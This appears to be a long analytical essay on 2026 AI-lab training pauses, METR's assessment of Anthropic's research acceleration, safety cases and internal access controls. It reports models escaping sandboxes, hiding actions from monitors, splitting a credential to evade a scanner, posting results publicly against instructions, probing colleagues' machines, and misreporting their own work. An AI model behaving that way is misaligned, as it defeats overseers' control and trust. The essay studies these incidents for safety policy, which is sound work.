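The last column is the weakest part of the record. OpenAI announced its October restart on the 23rd, about three weeks after the event, and the public had to take its word for both dates. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of misaligned AI, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but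 that they had not verified the fixes. Their review concerned the quality of the safeguards, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed which runs stopped or for how long.

### What the scope words leave out

OpenAI described its July pause as covering RL on its "latest models intended for deployment". The model behind the Hugging Face attack was one of several research models that OpenAI had begun training in May and June with no plan to release them, according to its later technical report on the incident. Read literally, the announced pause did not apply to the kind of model that had prompted it. The wider stop on running code in research clusters probably covered such models in practice, but that stop ended job by job, and it was the two-week pause that made headlines.

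"Intended for deployment" is also difficult to enforce because it describes a plan, and a scheduler cannot check a company's plans the way it can check whether a job executes code or has internet access. A team with a good reason to continue could truthfully call its run research. OpenAI's 7 August rule for Astra was easier to apply because it required extra monitoring for all inference with tools on a specified model.

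By September OpenAI was describing the July pause more loosely. It wrote of "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)", from which an outsider can learn very little. Fortune's headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), omits the fact that only some aspects of training had stopped, although the article includes it.

It is unclear whether the largest run had started when OpenAI put it on hold. On 18 August the company called it the "largest planned" run, which suggests that it had not, but two weeks later it wrote that it had "restarted" the run. If the run had not started, the hold delayed it but interrupted no progress. Either way, OpenAI carried on with smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to gather evidence that the largest run would be safe. That is a sensible use of small runs, but researchers can also learn from them how to make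 the largest one work better.

The September pause applied to the "most capable" models, so its scope depends on which models a company counts as most capable. GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra that OpenAI had planned to release in October, was apparently not among them. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI telling the Wall Street Journal that this model was a different case from the ones it had paused. OpenAI had stronger models internally than the one it was about to sell, so pausing the strongest need not have delayed its next product.

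Anthropic's pause matched the hazard more closely because it covered only "higher-risk RL environments", the tasks most likely to teach or reveal break-in attempts. That makes it a reasonable safety measure but a poor indicator of how fast development was moving. By the end of August, most of Anthropic's RL had resumed.

### Where the chips and the people went

OpenAI has published unusually direct evidence of work moving from paused models to others. When it restricted Astra to more secure environments on 7 August, the number of chips used for Astra-class RL fell by 59.2% over the following week. The number used for other model classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

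If Astra had 100 chips before the restriction, it lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. Those 50 chips were a 17.2% increase, so the other models must have started with about 290. The total number of chips used for RL therefore fell by only about 2%, from roughly 390 to 380, while Astra's share dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth. These figures cover only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed. OpenAI thought they fitted its researchers' reports that they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

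The shutdown of 20 July, by contrast, sharply reduced RL computing while teams rebuilt their work for the restricted system. This was probably because researchers could not avoid the restriction by switching models, since every model that ran code in training needed the same service. A company that wants to reduce total training would do better to limit something its projects share than to limit a single model.

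Some Astra training continued even in July. According to OpenAI, most of the chips assigned to Astra-class RL experiments between 20 July and 6 August were used to test the new safety and security measures, so a minority were used for something else. That period is a few days longer than the two-week pause, so the other work may have taken place outside the pause.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has transferred more than 100 technical staff from RL, pre-training and inference to other projects, including alignment, during the current delay. The transfer is better evidence of a real slowdown than the run's new date alone, because a company could postpone a run and have the same people spend the extra weeks preparing a better one.

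### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

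OpenAI hoped to put the same base model (the model that pre-training produces, before RL shapes its behaviour) through further RL and turn it into later members of the GPT-6 family. This was technically reasonable because RL can cause or correct the kind of faults Jain described. By stopping the release, the company gave up a product and some weeks of RL, but it kept the result of its pre-training and continued development.

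Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. In November, however, OpenAI listed the same decision as an example of pacing the development and release of its models. Both descriptions may be fair, since a model that misreports its work is both a bad product and a dangerous one. Because commercial and safety arguments both supported the decision, it reveals little about what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but safety researchers distrusted.

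### Safety cases as a condition for more training

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to safety cases, before continuing any frontier RL run.

In a safety case for an RL run, one claim might be that the model cannot reach the internet. The evidence might be a record of attempts to break out, and the developer would have to argue that those attempts were at least as clever as anything the model would try by itself. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long required safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the term to the decision to deploy a system. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, while the system is still changing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already held that developers should be able to explain why a system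 is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the guidelines ask for:

- **Alignment.** Developers should clean their training data with agents and manual checks, and adjust the graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block the run. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for how its reasoning looks may learn to disguise it.
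- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own sandboxes, research systems and every service the model could touch, using checkpoints from frontier runs as the attackers.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm results. Developers should keep transcripts of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

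Automatic pausing would be a clear improvement on the August arrangement, under which OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and gave staff up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore have carried on for an hour after detection.

The containment tests may explain why OpenAI wrote of documentation before "continuing" a run rather than "starting" one. Engineers need a checkpoint of a new model to test whether a sandbox can contain it, so some training has to come first. The developer must decide how much training it can safely do before it has the test results.

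The guidelines also let the company choose the thresholds, decide which runs count as frontier runs, and judge whether an argument is good enough. They cover only RL training, so a model that passes could still cause trouble when employees or customers use it. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. Seven weeks later it listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. Either its safety cases had become more rigorous in that time, or it was now using the term for documents that fell short of the ideal it had described in September.

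An outside reader could settle this by examining the written safety case before the run continued. Otherwise, the people who assess the case are likely to work for the same executives as the people who want to continue. Requiring a written case would still be useful, because staff who have to explain why a run is safe may notice that they do not know.

### Whether short pauses slow the frontier

Most of these pauses were for repairs, which often fixed real problems. During its April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the RL environments in its production mix, from broken tasks to rewards that a model could collect by cheating. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's staff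 patched what they found and tightened the network. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar earlier case, in which the company withdrew a long-running model from limited internal use after failures that its tests had missed. It turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued after the August announcement that pacing the frontier means giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and does not require a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, adds that nothing guarantees laboratories will take enough time. On Toner's account, a two-week pause that fixes the fault is long enough, even if the next model arrives on schedule.

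It may well arrive on schedule. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026, in the middle of the restrictions, than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. A count of experiments is a crude measure of progress, and the company also had more chips than a year earlier, but the figure makes it unlikely that research had slowed much overall.

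OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, although it had kept releasing models in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A six-week pause can noticeably shrink a lead of a few months, but whether it slows the frontier depends on what the other companies do in the meantime.

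The case for short pauses is weaker if the repairs do not last. OpenAI spent late July and August isolating its research systems from the internet, but in September a research model got out through a configuration error. Anthropic's security drive in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran, where its models broke into real systems. Both companies had worked hard on the weaknesses they knew about. A longer pause might have revealed others, but so might better testing while the runs continued, and OpenAI's agents found their escape routes within an 11-day pause.

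Anyone who wants a pause to slow progress, and not only to allow time for repairs, has to decide how the freed chips may be used. Drawing on its own August figures, OpenAI wrote that computing power stays valuable when new controls arrive and will naturally flow into other research, so debates about the pace of AI should cover how the affected computing power is used. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a pause that limits its total research computing.

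## Checking from inside whether the pace has slowed

Checking whether a laboratory has slowed down requires measuring how quickly its models improve, including unreleased ones. A list of paused runs is not enough, because the models may be improving faster through the work that continues. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, tried to measure this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, almost eight weeks after Amodei called for slower development. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

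### What METR could see

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units of text by which laboratories charge for their models, and METR used most of them to analyse data. The assessment was separate from METR's role as an embedded evaluator, which began in October.

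Anthropic gave METR access to records that laboratories normally guard closely. METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical figures on the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning, headcount, spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's own analyses of open questions about acceleration. METR also saw staff surveys and counts of the code that some research teams had written. Its team met often with two Anthropic researchers who METR believed knew the most there about measuring acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

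The unreleased models, which anyone tracking only Anthropic's launches would have missed, were especially useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic codenamed three recent ones Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this date let METR put a model Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

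METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It worked from records and interviews, so a mistake in Anthropic's test results could have carried over into METR's estimate.

One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A bigger limitation was the loss of a planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the assessment cannot help readers judge Anthropic's September claim that about 6% of its research computing had recently gone to safety.

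### Growth since October 2025

A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, rarely shows a trend over several years because early models fail almost all of its tasks and later ones solve almost all of them. The research group Epoch AI therefore designed the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of this index.

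Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before, according to METR's main estimate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR translated this into roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Gaining index points twice as fast does not mean that the models have become twice as capable.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which affects how many points a model gains by solving harder ones. Other reasonable choices gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

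The table turns each estimate into the time needed to repeat 24 months of earlier progress.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier one | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| Low end of its 95% interval | 1.5 | 16.0 |
| High end of its 95% interval | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Lowest result under other choices | 1.1 | 21.8 |
| Highest result under other choices | 2.9 | 8.3 |
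| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17.1 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | 1.7 | 14.1 |

A rate of 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration, so the benchmarks alone do not establish that Anthropic's pace has doubled. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also drew on interviews and on data it could not publish. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project agreed with the central judgement.

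Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 came from the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with that model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Those models continue the faster trend after Mythos. This makes it harder to believe that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and then continued at its old speed, which Mowshowitz points out someone could argue from the public releases alone.

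When METR added other companies' models to the analysis, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was and account for some of the apparent doubling. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

METR listed further reasons why it could be overestimating or underestimating the acceleration, which appear in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening. The estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because growth on the index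 has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, the point at which models solve nearly every task and scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

METR had not expected this result. Its staff had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on adding computing power. This makes it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for, but the hidden evidence is still just as hard to check.

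### What a two-week halt would change

METR's main estimate allows a rough comparison between a pause and a lasting change of speed. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic needs about 12.6 months to make the progress that used to take 24. Stopping all work for two weeks would raise that to about 13.1 months, while returning to the earlier rate would raise it to 24.

To return to the earlier average speed through halts alone, Anthropic would have to stop all work about 47% of the time, or roughly two weeks in every four. The pauses of 2026 were much smaller, since each left a good deal of work running. This calculation assumes that progress stops completely during a halt and then resumes at the same speed. In practice, researchers can use the time to plan better experiments, so the true delay could be shorter.

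A two-week halt would also be very hard to detect on the index. Over a year, it would lower the average rate from 1.9 to about 1.83 times the earlier rate. A complete six-week stop would lower it to about 1.68, still well inside METR's confidence interval. To find out whether a short pause had really happened, an evaluator would do better to check the scheduler's records of which jobs ran.

Anthropic's pauses in the spring and summer fell within the period METR measured. They may have prevented even faster progress, but the estimate of 1.9 already includes any effect they had.

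METR's result cannot show whether Amodei's September pledge failed. The faster growth began in October 2025, so about eleven months of it came before his essay of 12 September. METR then had less than seven weeks of work left, and Anthropic had probably begun training even the latest of the three models before the essay appeared. The evidence therefore does not support Infobae's headline, which translates as "Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", if it is read as a verdict on the pledge. Anthropic also had not promised in September to slow down on its own.

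The assessment is more useful as a baseline, which a manager who wanted to slow down in September would not have had. A later assessment could use the same index to compare growth after the essay with growth in the year before it, but it would need several new models, and the company would have to grant access again.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this estimate was subjective. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. But other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

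The interviews at least suggest how AI might speed up research. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code. With AI writing the code, they tried far more ideas. In this case AI was helping human researchers, and METR understood that it could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early "signs of life" of such autonomous work.

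Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's speed.

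Both numbers could be roughly right. Suppose that improving a model takes half desk work and half waiting for training runs and experiments to finish. If the desk work becomes 12 times as fast and the waiting stays the same, the whole process takes about 54% of its former time, so it runs only 1.85 times as fast. The even split is invented, but the example shows how employees can feel an enormous change while their company's models improve at about twice the old rate. It also suggests that as AI speeds up coding, chip supply will increasingly limit the pace.

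Counting code has similar problems. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's claim that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. In all of them, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Other people at METR disagreed with his modelling, and the assumption about quality is doubtful because an AI can easily write more lines than a task needs. Even if Kwa's estimate is right, it applies to one researcher, and a company whose researchers compete for the same chips may speed up by less.

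### The twofold threshold

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is reached when AI makes the company's research move twice as fast as it would without AI. The concern is that AI which greatly speeds up its own development could suddenly produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared safeguards.

The company addressed this threshold in its August 2026 risk report, which covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's main products and systems. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because models had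 saturated its best task-based tests.

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. It thought that describing this as roughly two would have informed readers better than describing it as less than two.

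The public statement was not false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate. But readers would most want to know whether acceleration might already have reached the threshold of exactly two, and only readers of the private version learned that it plausibly had. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

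METR gave its formal verdict in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

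METR's estimates for October do not settle the question, because they compare Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace, while the threshold compares it with what the pace would be without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace, which is below the threshold of two. However, Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If AI made research only 10% faster then, its total effect is 1.98. AI's effect would be far below the threshold with METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall acceleration, and far above it with the higher figure of 3. The evidence is close enough to the threshold that "plausible" is a fair description of it.

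In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so crossing the threshold would not automatically stop any training run. It would still matter, because a company that has said in advance what would worry it should have to explain why it is continuing when it happens.

METR had been more critical of the evidence in the previous risk report, from February. In its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low, but thought the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answers, and had counted one missing response as negative. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely, which is close to what METR later thought was happening.

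From the February report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about the risk. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

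By November METR had seen much more of the evidence and was more worried about the threshold. But outsiders could check its May review more easily, because that review criticised weaknesses in a survey that Anthropic had described publicly.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove non-public information from the public version, and METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, so Anthropic did not suppress the finding that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown.

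METR could publish much less of the supporting evidence. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It could publish the growth on the index with its confidence interval, and general findings from interviews and polls. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability better methods extract from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

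The missing analysis of bottlenecks is a good example of what outside readers lose. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate again. This may be the most alarming part of the assessment, but METR also wrote that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in the result. An outside expert who could see that information might well disagree with METR's conclusion.

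METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives readers another reason to want the evidence itself.

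ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to reach them. He accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an account of exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

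The safety argument for these redactions is serious. If the redacted pages explain which methods made Anthropic's research faster, its competitors could copy them, and an assessment meant to warn about acceleration would add to it. The argument is stronger for methods than for forecasts, from which the public might learn a good deal about the danger and a rival little about how to catch up. Many of the same redactions would serve both commercial secrecy and safety, so an outsider cannot tell which was the reason for a particular one.

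McCandlish was also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and the evidence he defended removing bears on whether the company had crossed one of its own thresholds. He may have been right about the danger of publishing it, but someone with no stake in the company would be a more convincing judge.

A laboratory can keep the evidence from competitors and still show it to others. Mowshowitz was willing to accept heavy redactions if METR could not have published otherwise. He also suggested that the US Congress should ask to see the full report, and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress would need technical help to interpret the data, since even METR and Anthropic found it ambiguous. But a second group of experts could at least tell the public whether they agreed with METR's interpretation.

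McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. To be useful, that analysis would have to give a figure for the acceleration caused by AI, with its date and method. METR found only that a threshold crossing was plausible, and under Anthropic's policy the company itself decides whether one has happened.

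## Limits on what a laboratory's own staff may see and use

Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from the public, and laboratories also keep information and tools from many of their own employees. They do this partly for safety, because someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The restrictions also protect trade secrets, and some make it harder for safety researchers to learn how dangerous a model is.

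Laboratories restrict AI agents separately from staff, for example by running them in sandboxes. But agents often work through an employee's account, so limiting what the employee can open usually limits the agent too.

### Permission to reach the weights

In July 2023 Anthropic recommended that nobody at an AI laboratory have permanent access to its most critical systems. Anyone who needed to use them would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason.

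By May 2025 the company had automated this procedure as part of ASL-3, the set of safeguards it activated with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Because a second person must approve, a thief who takes over one employee's account still has to deceive someone else. The permission expires automatically.

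Filling in the request probably takes a minute or two, but waiting for a second person to approve it can take much longer, especially if a job fails at three in the morning. The permission may also expire before a long repair is finished. Most engineers rarely face this delay, because they can use a model through an internal service without access to its weights.

ASL-3 also slowed some changes to code. Engineers had to sign every change to the repositories that hold weights and security systems cryptographically, to prove who made it, and wait for extra reviews of some changes. Anthropic used Claude to help with routine reviews and said these measures did not significantly reduce engineering speed, but it gave no figures.

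The ASL-3 standard did not cover the employees best placed to steal the model weights. On 14 May 2025, the month in which it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new term was defined mainly by access rather than skill, and covered anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. They would still need a colleague's approval and would leave a record, but Anthropic no longer had to show that its controls would stop them. In its announcement of ASL-3, Anthropic left better protection against sophisticated insiders for the future.

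Permanent access was also hard to abolish. During its security drive in spring 2026, Anthropic was still reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data, almost three years after it had recommended that nobody should have such access. Its 2025 report had already listed "exceptions and bypasses" among the problems the company needed to fix; an exception granted for one urgent job can last for years if nobody has to renew it.

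### Moving data out

Weights are hard to smuggle out because the files are so large. ASL-3 therefore limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Under the same limit, an engineer with a good reason to send out 20 gigabytes of test results would have to wait five and a half hours.

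Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to need time before they were tight enough to make undetected theft very difficult. In 2026 it went further and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. An engineer whose job needs an outside service now has to arrange an approved route before starting the job. Arranging the route can take longer than the transfer, though she may need to do it only once for each kind of job.

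OpenAI had a similar rule by July 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says the company kept internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval to use the internet. But in August 2026 OpenAI was still adding controls to isolate its riskier research from the internet, so the earlier rule probably had gaps or many exceptions.

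Limits on outgoing data do little to protect ideas. A description of a new training method might fill 100 kilobytes, which someone could send out in a tenth of a second under the same limit, and an engineer could also remember the method. To keep it secret, a laboratory has to limit who learns it.

### Need-to-know groups

OpenAI's limits on staff access became known as "information tenting". Employees could access only the projects they were cleared for. While the company was developing o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance.

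Under tenting, an engineer has to check what a colleague may know before asking for help, and may spend days on a fault that another team has already fixed. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but does not estimate how much time they lost. OpenAI said it had not tightened security in response to any specific breach.

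Other accounts describe a much less secretive company. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, from November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices describe longstanding worries about how widely information was available. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some of these complaints predate ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and therefore the tents. But both accounts could be true of the same period if OpenAI restricted conversations about a project while leaving its design readable in shared code. That would slow down honest employees while still letting a spy read the code.

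Internal AI tools make loose permissions more dangerous. In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find company documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Whether or not these allegations are true, a tool that searches every document an employee may open can collect in minutes what would once have taken days, so companies need to reconsider permissions that seemed harmless when the documents were hard to find.

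OpenAI told NDTV that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. One of NDTV's sources said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

### Internal use of unreleased models

Laboratories can also restrict which models their staff may use. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier safety plans, says that the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before its full alignment audit is complete. The company then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable time. Engineers therefore had little or no wait, but they could be giving a model real work before anyone had finished checking its behaviour.

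The long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from internal use shows why the order matters. It had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about distances between points, but it had also worked around restrictions. In one task, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them later.

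Although the agent had caused the problem, the suspension affected employees, who had to work without a useful tool or use a weaker model. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks with new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to get into machines that belonged to other OpenAI employees, which is a good argument for strict permissions on staff accounts.

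Employees who regained access to the model had to supervise it more closely. A monitor could pause a session at any point, and the user then had to review what the model had done and decide whether to continue. A single false alarm could therefore halt an overnight task until the user returned in the morning. OpenAI had made the first version deliberately cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

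OpenAI disclosed the suspension on 20 July 2026, several weeks after it began restoring access. By then nobody outside the company could have checked whether employees had stopped using the model, and OpenAI did not say how long they had gone without it.

### The August halt on Astra work

OpenAI's next restriction covered much more work. On 7 August the company paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists these requirements, which include isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the halt the same day, but its information came from OpenAI, so it does not independently confirm that the work stopped.

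Under the rule, an Astra job stayed off until its team had moved it to a compliant environment, whereas jobs normally run until somebody objects. This made the order much easier to enforce than a general request for caution, and it gave every team a reason to finish the security work. It also caused long delays. Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still waiting, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. The company's own figures on computing power showed that researchers could avoid much of the delay by working on other models.

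Safety researchers also had to wait, because their jobs needed the same secure environments as everyone else's. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because the company needed evidence about Astra's behaviour to decide whether to continue with it.

A government can also restrict a laboratory's staff, with less regard for the work they do. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A foreign engineer using Mythos 5 to find security flaws would have lost access at once, whatever her role or record. A critic in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that such blunt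 restrictions slow security repairs and drive people to less transparent workarounds. By the end of August, customers were using Fable 5 again.

### Records of what staff do

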